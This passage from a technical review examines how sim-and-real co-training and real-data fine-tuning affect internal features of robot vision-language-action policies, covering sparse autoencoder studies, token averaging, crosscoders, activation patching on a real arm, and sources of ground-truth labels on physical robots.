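A further experiment shows that the boundaries between the three cases are loose. Lei and colleagues trained policies with an adversarial term that makes the domains harder to tell apart, at three strengths. At the highest strength, the encodings overlapped, and closer alignment went with lower success. At the moderate strength, the encodings were close but distinguishable, and closer alignment still helped slightly. The researchers class the encodings without the term as mostly disjoint, but in their main text they describe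 ordinary co-training as partially aligned.

### Aligned clouds and shared features

None of these measurements compares individual features. The Wasserstein distance compares the distribution of activations in each domain, regardless of what each activation represents. Suppose a grasp has an activation of +1 in the simulator and −1 on the robot, and an approach has the reverse. If each domain contains equal numbers of grasps and approaches, the two distributions are identical and the distance is zero, but a probe for "grasp" trained in the simulator would be wrong on every real frame.

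A policy could also use the same grasp feature in both domains even when a classifier can easily tell the domains apart. It could store the domain along one direction and the grasp feature along another, and a feature can keep working when activations shift along other directions. Lei and colleagues also normalized the activations within each domain before measuring the distance. If this included subtracting each domain's average, it removed any fixed offset between the domains, so the distance could be small even if the offset was large enough to push a probe's output past its threshold.

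They acknowledge that they studied how the two sets of representations relate and didn't characterize what the representations encode. Their results make a shared "mug in gripper" feature plausible, but nobody has tested for one in these policies.

How frames are paired may also matter in practice. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) aligns simulated and real encodings with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. On two real tasks with new textures or starting poses, the method succeeded in 70% and 40% of attempts, compared with 30% and 0% for plain co-training. Its training samples are aligned in time, so it tends to match frames from similar stages of a task. Lei and colleagues tried the method without this pairing step, and it did no better than plain co-training on their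 real robot. Their tasks were also different, so the missing step may not be the reason.

### Results on the real robot

Lei and colleagues compared several ways to change the balance between alignment and distinguishability. Optimal transport and the adversarial term both push the encodings together. Another method gives the policy a label for its domain and can blend two predictions when it runs, one made with the label and one without:

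$$\tilde s = (1+\lambda)\,s_{\text{label}} - \lambda\,s_{\text{no label}} .$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the policy uses only the prediction made with the label, and with $\lambda = -0.5$ it averages the predictions made with and without it. The researchers also combined the label with the adversarial term, so that the label identifies the domain while the rest of the encoding becomes more alike for simulated and real data. The table gives successes out of 30 at mixing ratios of 0.016, 0.1 and 0.3, in that order.

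| Method | NutAssembly | MugCleanup | MugHang | Mean, best ratio per task | Mean, all ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | 17, 11, 16 | 16, 9, 7 | 8, 13, 7 | 15.3 | 11.6 |
| Optimal transport | 15, 17, 11 | 8, 15, 15 | 11, 9, 4 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Adversarial term | 13, 13, 15 | 6, 14, 11 | 10, 14, 7 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| Domain label | 15, 14, 11 | 6, 17, 14 | 8, 14, 10 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Label and adversarial term, $\lambda = 0$ | 20, 17, 11 | 15, 19, 14 | 15, 17, 13 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
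| Label and adversarial term, $\lambda = -0.5$ | 23, 15, 18 | 11, 22, 17 | 18, 15, 8 | 21.0 | 16.3 |

Policies trained only on real data succeeded 11, 8 and 6 times, an average of 8.3, though the published figure is 8.6. The published averages for the other methods use the best ratio for each task. Choosing the best of three results from the same trials favours lucky results, so the right-hand column averages all nine results. The best combined method still leads, with 54% compared with 39% for plain co-training. The published average for that combined method is 21 out of 30, or 70%, but the figure in the paper's text is about 74%.

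Neither alignment nor knowledge of its domain helped the policy much alone, so these results fit the idea that a policy needs both. They don't show that the combined policy shares more features between the simulator and the robot.

Closer alignment can also fail to improve performance. In *BEACON*, Zhang, Qi and Yang (2026) compared their own method, which gives more weight to the most relevant simulated examples, with a penalty that directly reduces the difference between the two domains' encodings. The penalty produced the closest alignment on both tasks where they measured it, but their method performed better. When a real arm stacked blocks from starting positions outside the real demonstrations, strict success fell from 0.40 to 0.05 with the penalty and from 0.55 to 0.35 with their method. With plain co-training, which applies less alignment pressure, it fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

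### The same feature can lead to different actions

If a policy knows its domain, it can respond differently to the same feature. Suppose $s$ is 1 when the gripper surrounds a mug and 0 otherwise, in the simulator and on the robot alike. The policy has learned to close more gently on real mugs, with a closing speed in centimetres per second of

$$v = (2 - d)\,s ,$$

where $d$ is 0 in the simulator and 1 on the robot. A probe for $s$ would pass every test in both domains. But switching the feature on adds 2 cm/s in the simulator and only 1 cm/s on the robot. In a more complicated policy, the effect could vanish or reverse. So even a feature that both domains share need not have the same causal role in each, and researchers would have to steer it in both to find out.

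Behaviour gives some indirect support for this possibility. Wei and colleagues found that a co-trained policy moved the block more like the human demonstrators in the target domain and more like the simulator's motion planner in the source domain. They also looked for the training examples most similar to each action a policy took on the real robot. Most were real, although the policy had learned from ten times as many simulated demonstrations. However, their similarity measure included the encoded images, from which the domain is easy to identify. Real images may have matched real examples partly because they look alike, so the comparison can't show which examples the policy learned its action from.

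### Human and robot data

Researchers have found similar patterns in policies trained on demonstrations by both people and robots, where both domains are real and the main difference is the body. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of the robot data used to pretrain the VLA π0.5, then fine-tuned each version on the same mixture of human and robot data. The human data didn't help versions with little or no pretraining, but with the most diverse pretraining it raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%, and accuracy at sorting eggs by colour from 57% to 78%.

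On a t-SNE map, human and robot activations were separate without pretraining and overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. Each point is an average over 200 output tokens, which the researchers describe as corresponding roughly to the task. The overlap therefore suggests that the model represents "sorting eggs" similarly for a person and a robot, but it gives little information about a brief event such as a grasp.

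A shared feature could also have different causal roles for human and robot data. Kareer and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate how far a human hand was open, so the model learned its gripper commands only from robot data. Even if a "hand around the egg" feature was active for both bodies, only the robot examples taught the model to close the gripper in response.

The amount of data may matter as well as its diversity. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human data lowered performance when the training set was small and began to help at about 1,000 hours. Extra supervision during pretraining also made the human and robot representations overlap more on a two-dimensional map.

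A policy's prediction targets can also change the alignment. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for two-armed robots on human and robot demonstrations, with and without the added task of predicting how the scene would change. Human and robot activations stayed apart on a two-dimensional map when policies only imitated actions, but came together when policies also predicted the scene. A cup ends up on its saucer whether a hand or a gripper moves it, so training on scene prediction favors similar representations of both cases.

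Separate clusters on a map don't establish that two domains use separate parts of a network. If the policies that only imitated actions had encoded human and robot data fully separately, the human data should have had no effect on the robot. Yet adding human data made these policies perform worse than training on robot data alone on two of three tasks, and the robot tried to copy human-like motions that it couldn't carry out. The map may not have shown some overlap, or the human examples may have changed weights that the robot's actions also depend on.

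Broad similarity can also hide mismatches between body parts. *LACE* (Zhang, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2026) found that standard vision networks failed to match human hands with robot hands, even though they had learned rich categories of everyday objects. *LACE* trained the networks to match corresponding body parts, using the robot's joint angles to locate its parts in the images. This improved transfer in policies that had seen no robot demonstrations of the task. A co-trained policy built on an unaligned vision network might therefore have a "cup" feature that works for both bodies but separate features for the hand and the gripper.

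## What happens to features and circuits when a policy is fine-tuned on real data?

Fine-tuned VLAs contain some features that work across many tasks and others that fire only in a few recordings, and researchers disagree about the proportions. There is less evidence on whether a feature keeps its meaning through fine-tuning on real data. The main studies fitted a new dictionary to each finished policy and did not track individual features through fine-tuning.

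### Five possible outcomes for a feature

Suppose a policy has a "bowl grasped" feature before fine-tuning. Any of these things could happen to it:

| Outcome | What changes | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Nothing important | The old feature still fires on grasps |
| Rotated | A different direction now carries the grasp | The old probe does worse, and a new one works |
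| Reused | The old direction now follows something else, such as a closed gripper | The old feature still fires, but on the wrong frames |
| Drowned | The feature remains among many new ones tied to particular episodes | The old probe works, but a new SAE finds few general features |
| Removed | Nothing in the activations separates grasps from other frames | Old and new probes both fail |

Reuse is easy to miss because the feature stays active and its activations may still look sensible. Drowning is easy to mistake for removal. If a policy has 100 general features and 900 episode-specific ones, 10% are general. If fine-tuning adds another 1,000 episode-specific features, the share falls to 5% even though all 100 general features remain. An SAE with a fixed number of features may also leave out some general features that the policy still has.

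### General features and memorized ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) measured how many features of fine-tuned VLAs are general. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and memorized if it is tied to one episode, scene or narrow variant of a task. They studied two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on the simulated LIBERO tasks and the other on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real Franka arms in many places, as well as a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO.

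At each time step, they averaged the activations of all tokens in a layer into one vector and fitted an SAE to these averages. They then labelled 30 features by hand for each of the two datasets, or so their description suggests, half of them general and half memorized, and trained a small classifier to label the rest. It uses four measurements:

- $o$, how many times the feature switches on in an episode where it fires
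- $c$, the share of episodes in which it fires
- $a$, its average strength
- $r$, how much of the episode a firing lasts

The classifier turns these into a probability that the feature is general. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the two fitted versions are

$$P_{\mathrm{LIBERO}} = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r),$$
$$P_{\mathrm{DROID}} = \sigma(-1.78 + 0.74\,o + 2.36\,c + 0.35\,a - 1.04\,r).$$

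A feature therefore looks general if it fires in short bursts, several times per episode, across many episodes. The results for π0.5's vision-language backbone and for OpenVLA were as follows.

| Policy | Dataset | Episodes analysed | Tasks | General features in one layer | General features in all layers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO (simulated) | 1,693 | 40 | 32 of 2,044 (1.6%) | 188 of 7,175 (2.6%) |
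| π0.5 | DROID (real) | 2,000 | 1,545 | 104 of 2,046 (5.1%) | 719 of 6,649 (10.8%) |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Goal (simulated) | 428 | 10 | 8 of 1,775 (0.45%) | 42 of 9,389 (0.45%) |

The OpenVLA figures need some caution because the study's appendix names a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite, but the activations came from the Goal suite. If both descriptions are right, the policy was processing tasks it hadn't been fine-tuned on.

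Memorized features can still have a clear meaning. Swann and colleagues inspected 120 randomly chosen features and judged 95 of them interpretable. One feature in the DROID policy fired most strongly when the arm grasped a chess piece in a particular office, and more weakly on chessboards elsewhere.

Some of the general features tracked the stages of a task. In the LIBERO policy, one fired when the gripper first grasped an object and again when it put the object down, so it fired twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. When the researchers steered a feature in simulation that normally fired when the gripper was lined up above an object, the arm approached the object and hovered over it without picking it up. But many other features with clear meanings had little or no predictable effect when steered.

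### What the classifier misses

The classifier can mislabel a general feature as memorized if the feature fires only once per episode. Swann and colleagues found one in the LIBERO policy that fired during the first 20 steps in 73% of episodes, whatever the scene or task, apparently because the arm was in its starting position. It had $o = 1.00$, $c = 0.732$, $a = 0.037$ and $r = 0.127$, which gives a 0.27 probability of being general, so the classifier labelled it memorized. Even if it had fired once in every episode, the probability would have been only 0.37.

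A feature for grasping lids in the DROID policy had a similar problem. It fired in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mentioned a lid, and it responded to metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes. But few episodes involved lids, and the feature stayed active for nearly all of each one that did, so the classifier gave it a probability of only about 0.18 of being general. The researchers acknowledge that their figures probably understate the number of general features as a result.

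The two classifiers also have different decision boundaries. With the same measurements, the starting-position feature's probability of being general rises from 0.27 to 0.64 under the DROID formula, which classifies it as general. Some of the difference between 1.6% and 5.1% could therefore come from the change of classifier. Applying both formulas to both policies would show how much. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measurements and divides general features into those that describe the present and those that predict what comes next. It may also undercount features that fire once per episode.

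### Does real data produce more general features?

The DROID policy had a larger share of general features than the LIBERO policy, but we can't attribute this to the data being real, because DROID is also far larger and more varied. π0.5 was trained on all of its roughly 75,000 episodes, and the 2,000 that Swann and colleagues analysed contain 1,545 different instructions. The LIBERO episodes cover 40 tasks in about 20 visual environments. The researchers attribute the difference to DROID's size and diversity. A small real dataset recorded on one table might produce as many memorized features as LIBERO did.

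The two policies did have features with similar meanings. Like the grasp-and-place feature in the LIBERO policy, one in the DROID policy fired when the gripper closed on an object and when it put the object down, but not while carrying it, though its timing was less precise. Both features came from the same layer, and both policies started from π0.5. The same label therefore describes a feature on both simulated and real data, but the study doesn't compare the two features' directions. Both policies could have inherited the same direction from π0.5, or each could have learned its own.

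It is also unclear when these features formed. Swann and colleagues fitted an SAE to a version of SigLIP that had not been trained on robot data. SigLIP is a pretrained image encoder of the kind π0.5 uses. The SAE's features didn't switch on and off with events such as grasps, so they concluded that the policies' features emerged during robotic fine-tuning. But π0.5 had been trained on over 10,000 hours of robot data before this fine-tuning. Fitting an SAE to π0.5 just before fine-tuning would show which features were already there.

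### Longer training and knowledge insulation

Swann and colleagues also found that as fine-tuning on DROID continued, features fired in fewer episodes and stayed on for longer in each, both signs of memorization. A version trained with knowledge insulation showed the opposite pattern. This technique stops the training signal from the part of the model that generates movements from changing the vision-language backbone, which learns from other targets instead.

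The effect was small, though. The median probability that a feature was general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. With knowledge insulation it was 0.206, but the insulated version also started from different weights, so the technique may not be the only cause of the difference. The researchers describe the evidence as weak. According to their appendix, the LIBERO and DROID policies in the main comparison were both trained with knowledge insulation, so the technique evidently doesn't prevent most features from being classed as memorized.

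### The dispute over averaging and naming

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low share of general features to averaging all the tokens of a frame. They also object that naming a feature from episodes where it fires does not test whether the name fits other episodes.

The objection to averaging is plausible. A frame in π0.5 has 768 image tokens, plus tokens for the instruction and the robot's state. A grasp that appears in only four image tokens, with a strength of 10 in each, has a strength of about 0.05 in the average. A tabletop that fills half the image contributes to hundreds of tokens. An SAE that keeps only the 100 strongest features may therefore represent the scene and drop the grasp. Scene features are likely to be tied to a few episodes.

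Swann and colleagues averaged the tokens in each time step because they treated the time step, with its one observation and one action, as the natural unit, and because storing every token for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. When they kept the instruction's words separate but still averaged each camera's image tokens, they found fewer than ten general features per layer. But this test would also have missed any general features that are visible only in particular parts of the image.

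The objection to naming is only partly right, because Swann and colleagues did check their hand-labelled features on held-out episodes, though only by eye. Ahmed and colleagues' fixed numerical thresholds are a stricter test. Randomness in fitting the dictionaries is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because two of Ahmed and colleagues' OpenVLA dictionaries, fitted from different starting points, shared 81–83% of their named features. Swann and colleagues also found that the strongest features reappeared in repeated fits.

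Both studies could be right, because Ahmed and colleagues emphasize the share of features that are memorized, while Swann and colleagues emphasize how many are general. Even if 99% of the 16,384 features in Ahmed and colleagues' dictionary for OpenVLA were memorized, about 164 could still be general, many more than the eight that Swann and colleagues found in one layer. The studies also used different layers and tests of generality, so comparing their totals can't isolate the effect of averaging.

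### What averaging does to the robot's actions

Grant and colleagues tested averaging by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while running policies in simulation. In their comparison of five VLAs, averaging the action tokens nearly eliminated success in π0.5 but made little difference in SmolVLA.

| Model | Normal success | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
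| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action generator | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging tokens severely hurt π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. The other three policies tolerated averaging, and X-VLA did better with it than with separate tokens.

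The result for the π0.5 backbone is more relevant to the dispute, because Swann and colleagues took their main examples from layer 5 of that backbone. In one LIBERO suite, Grant and colleagues found that averaged reconstructions reduced success to 0% at every layer from 0 to 12, while layers 14 to 17 kept 60–85%. So averaging the tokens in layer 5 leaves out information that the policy needs.

This doesn't show that features found in the average are false, or that the missing ones are general. Replacing every token with the same vector removes the differences between parts of the image, so the policy can no longer use that layer to locate anything. A feature for "arm in its starting position" could be accurate in the average and still useless for locating a bowl. Swann and colleagues also steered by adding a direction to the original activations, which keeps the differences between parts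 of the image.

How researchers put the reconstruction back into the network also matters. In a smaller test, Grant and colleagues added the SAE's change to the original activations instead of replacing them. With averaged tokens, success rose from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. They didn't report this test for π0.5. The low starting figures for GR00T and X-VLA are hard to reconcile with the table, and the paper is inconsistent about which method produced the table's results for those two models.

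The best choice can differ even within one policy. X-VLA could still generate movements with averaging, but averaging worked poorly when Grant and colleagues tried to restore a missing instruction. They replaced the instruction with filler words and added back the difference the real instruction would have made to the activations. The robot completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 episodes with an SAE fitted to separate tokens, but in only 2 with one fitted to averages.

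These results show that averaging can discard information a policy acts on, but not what share of features is general. To measure how averaging affects that share, researchers would have to fit both kinds of SAE to the same recordings, with the same dictionary size and definition of "general".

### Reusing an old dictionary

So far, each dictionary has been fitted to the policy it describes. A researcher who has named features in a simulation-trained policy would prefer to keep the same dictionary after fine-tuning. To test whether it still fits, they can run the fine-tuned policy on new frames and measure how much of the variance in its activations the dictionary explains.

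Grant and colleagues report a related test on X-VLA. At the first layer, a dictionary fitted to LIBERO activations left 1% of the variance unexplained on those activations and 66% on activations from tasks with WidowX, a different simulated robot arm. By the middle of the network, a LIBERO dictionary did no better on WidowX activations than always predicting the average activation. The test shows that a dictionary can fail badly outside the environment it was fitted to, but it isn't a clean measure of fine-tuning because the robot and the scenes changed.

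A feature can work when reconstruction is poor, because its direction can still separate grasps from other frames after the activations shift as a whole. Researchers therefore have to test each named feature separately.

Another approach is to fit one dictionary to both versions of the policy. Grant and colleagues point out that separate SAEs give each model its own set of features, which makes comparison difficult, and they list shared dictionaries as a possible solution. A crosscoder is a shared dictionary of this kind that researchers can use to compare a network before and after fine-tuning. Both versions process the same input, giving activations $h$ and $h'$, and the crosscoder reconstructs both from one set of feature strengths $f_i$:

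$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\,u_i, \qquad \hat h' = b' + \sum_i f_i\,u'_i .$$

Each feature has one direction in the old network, $u_i$, and one in the new network, $u'_i$. If the two are nearly the same, fine-tuning barely changed the feature. If both are long but point in different directions, the feature rotated. If $u'_i$ is close to zero, the feature has apparently disappeared, and if $u_i$ is close to zero, it is apparently new. The inputs can be unlabelled real images, so this comparison doesn't need a simulator.

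The word "apparently" matters because the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look new. Take one feature that contributes an amount $m$ to one network's activation. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the crosscoder chooses the contribution $q$ that minimizes

$$(m-q)^2 + \lambda q, \qquad \text{which gives } q = \max(0,\; m - \lambda/2).$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and fine-tuning strengthens a feature's contribution from 0.2 to 1.0. The crosscoder gives the feature a contribution of 0 in the old network and 0.75 in the new one, so fine-tuning appears to have created a feature that the old network already had. A probe trained on the old network could reveal the mistake.

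### Which layers change

Grant and colleagues gave OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT the same simulated images and measured the cosine similarity of their average activations, where 1 means the averages point in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, declined from 0.997 to 0.980 between layers 16 and 28, and was between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes the final third of the network.

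This suggests that features in early and middle layers are more likely to survive, but the measure is coarse. If an average activation has a length of 100, adding a perpendicular vector of length 4, which could be an important feature, still leaves a similarity above 0.999. An average over images can also stay the same while the differences between images change, and features consist of those differences.

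The comparison also didn't test the effect of real data, because both versions had been fine-tuned for simulated tasks. They differed in how they produced actions. Four OpenVLA-OFT policies fine-tuned on different LIBERO suites were much more alike, with last-layer similarities of 0.973 to 0.992. Changing the action format therefore affected late layers more than changing the tasks did.

### Circuits in robot policies

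A circuit could survive even if some of its features rotated, as long as the same parts still passed the same information to each other. Testing this would require tracing the circuit in the same policy before and after fine-tuning on real data. Neither Swann and colleagues nor Grant and colleagues did this.

The experiment by Grant and colleagues that comes closest to answering this question used a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 recordings of people controlling the arm in seven tasks, and the resulting policy succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then recorded the activations of two layers in the policy's action expert during one task and inserted them while the arm was supposed to do another. The arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 attempts, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. Inserting random activations of the same size made the arm switch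 tasks in one of 48 attempts.

The researchers had seen similar switching in simulation with the same two layers and interpret it as evidence that the action expert contains movement programs tied to fixed positions. On the real arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the object's old position.

But these were the last two of the expert's 18 layers, and the researchers replaced the activations for all 50 action tokens at every step, so nothing the live policy computed could change the output much. When they did this in simulation with the same starting noise as in the recording, they got exactly the recorded action. The arm was therefore close to replaying a recording, and would go to the object's old position whatever the policy had learned. Without the inserted activations, the fine-tuned policy reached for the object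 in its new place.

The starting noise has a practical lesson for other tests. π0.5 begins with random noise $\epsilon$ and turns it into an action. If the inserted activations fix all the corrections but the new run starts from different noise, the result is

$$a_{\mathrm{final}} = a_{\mathrm{source}} + (\epsilon_{\mathrm{new}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{source}}).$$

In simulation, using different noise from the original run produced errors of 2.18 and 3.73 in two trials, when the action had a size of 1.03. On the real arm, the switching looked weak until Grant and colleagues reused the original noise. A researcher who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the mechanism.

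Near-replay also limits what we can learn from their test of dataset size. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 simulated episodes. At each size, the inserted activations redirected the arm in all 54 attempts, and they concluded that the amount of data didn't affect the binding to positions. But activations inserted this late would probably redirect the arm however much data the policy had seen.

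A direction earlier in the network is a better candidate for a before-and-after test. In simulation, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words and added one direction at layer 2 of the backbone. The policy completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 for a random direction. The intervention was not a replay, because the rest of the network still had to process the scene and produce the movements. If the same direction still selected the same task after researchers fine-tuned the policy on real data, that would be good evidence that this part of the mechanism had survived.

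### Evidence from language models

When a language model is fine-tuned, some of its internal mechanisms can survive while others change. In the two earlier studies that Tsatsos reviews, the components that track objects survived fine-tuning, but some training methods gave a model a distinct mechanism for refusing requests. The probe results of Tsatsos and Dingeto were just as mixed.

These results show that a circuit can survive fine-tuning, but they are weak evidence that one in a robot policy will. A language model still receives and produces text after fine-tuning, whereas a robot policy may get new cameras, a different arm and a different action format. The action format alone can noticeably change the late layers of OpenVLA. A circuit for tracking objects in text may also be useful for many tasks in the new data, so fine-tuning would tend to preserve it. But a robot policy fine-tuned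 on a few hundred recordings from one table may fit them just as well by memorizing where the bowl usually is as by locating it.

Researchers disagree about which part of a robot policy fine-tuning damages. Grant and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which a fine-tuned π0.5 failed on a real robot when people moved the objects. Huang and colleagues blame changes in the part that processes images. Grant and colleagues instead blame the part that generates actions, because their probes still worked almost perfectly. But those probes identified the kind of instruction, so their accuracy doesn't show that the policy still represented the positions of real objects correctly.

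## What can replace the simulator's labels on a real robot?

Researchers can check whether a policy still represents the positions of real objects only if they know where those objects were. Sensors, cameras and people can provide many of the labels that the simulator did. They work well for the position of the arm and of visible objects, but poorly for contact force, friction and objects hidden behind the hand. Ahmed and colleagues labelled recordings of a real arm automatically and found features whose names still fit on new attempts. However, they fitted the dictionary and chose the names afresh on the robot, so they reused only the method, not the interpretation.

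### What each source can label

Facts about the world have to be measured, but some labels need no sensor. For example, "gripper closing next" describes the policy's own command, and the robot's computer can record every command exactly.

| Source | What it labels well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands | The coming action | Whether the robot carried it out |
| Joint and hand sensors | Position and motion of the arm, opening of the hand | Which object is in the hand, slow slips |
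| Object masks from cameras | Position of visible objects | Hidden objects, forces |
| Motion capture | Precise position of objects with markers | Forces, friction, objects whose markers are out of sight |
| Force sensors | Contact and its strength | Which object made contact |
| Human annotation | Stages of a task, kinds of failure | Forces, the exact moment of contact |

Joint sensors measure the arm's joint angles, which can be combined with the lengths of its segments to calculate the hand's position. They can also indicate a grasp. When a robot picks up or opens something, *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) marks contact at the frame in which the gripper stops closing. That rule needs a second check, because a gripper that misses the object also stops when its fingers meet.

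Motion alone can lead researchers to features that affect a policy's success. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* approximates the path of the robot's hand with straight lines and treats the points where they join as possible events. In simulation, switching off individual OpenVLA features that changed at recurring events cut success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off random features had almost no effect. In π0.5's action expert, however, switching off features chosen only for high average activity disrupted the policy just as badly. The method also misses anything that leaves the hand's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

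An object mask is the set of pixels that belong to an object. With a depth camera, researchers can turn the mask into the object's position, but they first have to calibrate the camera by finding its position and orientation relative to the robot. *ForceHarness* (2026) reports median calibration errors of 4.1 mm and 0.28°. At a distance of one metre, the 0.28° error alone shifts the object's position by 4.9 mm. With errors of this size, researchers can label whether a bowl is near the gripper but not whether the two are touching.

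Motion capture uses several cameras around the room to track reflective markers on the objects. It does not depend on the policy's own camera, so it is an independent check. But the markers change how an object looks, so researchers should put them where the policy's camera can't see them.

People can label the stage of a task or the kind of failure, but they make mistakes. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody and Huang, 2023) cites disagreements between expert labellers of up to 25% in medical research and about 30% in the analysis of satellite images. Contact is especially hard to judge by eye. *FEEL (Force-Enhanced Egocentric Learning)* (2026), a dataset of first-person videos with force measurements, includes moments of contact that look almost the same as the frames around them but stand out in the force readings.

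### Contact force

*Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes dedicated force sensors, torque sensors inside the joints, and estimates from indirect signals such as motor current. Estimates from the joints start from a model of the torque that the arm's own motion requires. *IMPACT* (2026) subtracts this from the measured torque and attributes the remainder to an outside force:

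$$\tau_{\mathrm{measured}} - \tau_{\mathrm{model}} \approx J(q)^\top F .$$

$F$ is the external force and torque at the hand, and $J(q)$ relates them to the joints for the arm's current position $q$. The estimate includes the weight of anything in the hand. A 500-gram bowl pulls down with 4.9 newtons, so a researcher who labels every frame above 2 newtons as "touching the table" would mislabel every frame in which the arm carries the bowl.

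Errors in the model also appear as forces. *ForceHarness* reports that on a Franka arm without a wrist force sensor, joint friction appeared as an external force. When the arm was at rest with an empty hand, consecutive readings differed by a median of 1.07 newtons. Letting the arm settle before measuring reduced this to 0.08 newtons. The procedure takes more than a second, so it can provide labels during a pause but not during a quick touch.

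Researchers can check a force estimate when they already know the true force. *FACTR 2* (2026) includes five minutes of a Franka arm moving without contact, when the external torque should be zero. For five more minutes, a person pushed the arm, and the researchers treated the manufacturer's torque estimate as the true value. They couldn't repeat the contact test on the Piper arm because it has no external torque sensor.

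### Friction and hidden objects

Friction is difficult to label because an object that isn't slipping reveals only a lower limit. If the fingers press with force $F_n$ and the object pulls sideways with force $F_t$, a steady grip shows only that

$$\mu \ge \frac{F_t}{F_n},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. With 10 newtons of pressure and 2 newtons of sideways pull, $\mu$ could be 0.3 or 0.9. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) notes that robots accordingly often estimate friction from touch sensors and the first signs of slip.

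The simplest substitute is a separate measurement. In *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025), researchers pulled a small vehicle with a force gauge until it slipped. The 45 pulls gave friction coefficients of about 0.69 on tile, 0.84 on acrylic and 1.02 on cardboard. A similar test could have given a reference value for the oily sheet that Kumar and colleagues' robot crossed. But it gives one value for the whole surface, so it would miss a dry patch in the oil.

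Labelling friction moment by moment takes more equipment. *Friction Estimation for In-Hand Planar Motion* (2025) used a gripper with sensors on each finger for force and slip speed. The researchers could compare their estimator with the true friction in simulation, and they added a rule of thumb to improve the estimator on real data. Walking robots can probe the ground by pressing and rubbing it with their feet, but *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision* (2024) points out that these motions restrict how the robot moves.

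Hidden objects sometimes become visible later, and researchers can then go back and label the earlier frames. *Contact-Anchored Policies* does something similar for contact. Once the gripper has closed, the method uses the recorded camera motion to mark the contact point in all earlier frames. For frames after the grasp, it assumes that the object moves rigidly with the gripper, so a slip would make those labels wrong.

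### Labels that share the policy's errors

A label that looks independent can still come from the same sensor as the policy's input. Suppose researchers want to know whether glare on the camera damages a "bowl grasped" feature, and they locate the bowl using masks from that camera's images. If glare hides a grasped bowl, the mask disappears and the feature may switch off too. The label and the feature would then agree, so the feature would seem to work even though both are wrong.

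Foody and Huang show how large this effect can be. A classifier usually looks worse than it is when its errors are unrelated to those in the reference, but it can look much better than it is when both tend to be wrong on the same cases. One of their simulations tested a classifier no better than a coin toss against a reference that was wrong in 30% of cases, and the classifier was wrong in all of those cases too. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, this classifier appears to have a precision and a hit rate of 0.80.

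Medical tests have the same problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes an invented example in which a test detects 80% of cases. The test appears to detect 96% when it is compared with a reference test that finds only half of the cases, because both tests tend to find the same patients.

An estimator trained in simulation can also share errors with the policy. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) trains a network to estimate properties such as an object's position from exactly the same sensor history that the policy receives. The paper soundly uses this network to measure how much information the sensors contain. But on a robot with a faulty joint sensor, the network would be a poor reference for checking a policy feature, because the fault would affect both. *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) trains a policy to represent contact by making a small decoder predict the simulator's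 contact labels from the policy's activations. On a robot, the decoder's output would itself be an interpretation to test, so it could not serve as the label.

When the corruption is artificial, researchers can avoid the problem by adding noise only to the policy's copy of the image and making the masks from the clean original. If the glare or sensor fault is real, they need a separate instrument, such as a second camera that the policy doesn't use.

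### How MIND names features

In their method, MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), Ahmed and colleagues fix a list of possible names, which they call concepts, before examining any activations. State concepts describe the scene or the robot, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the upcoming action.

The SAE encodes each token separately, rather than averaging the tokens as Swann and colleagues did, so a feature's meaning includes where in the input it fires. Ahmed and colleagues read a decision from the token that produces that part of the action, and a state from the last token of the instruction or the first action token.

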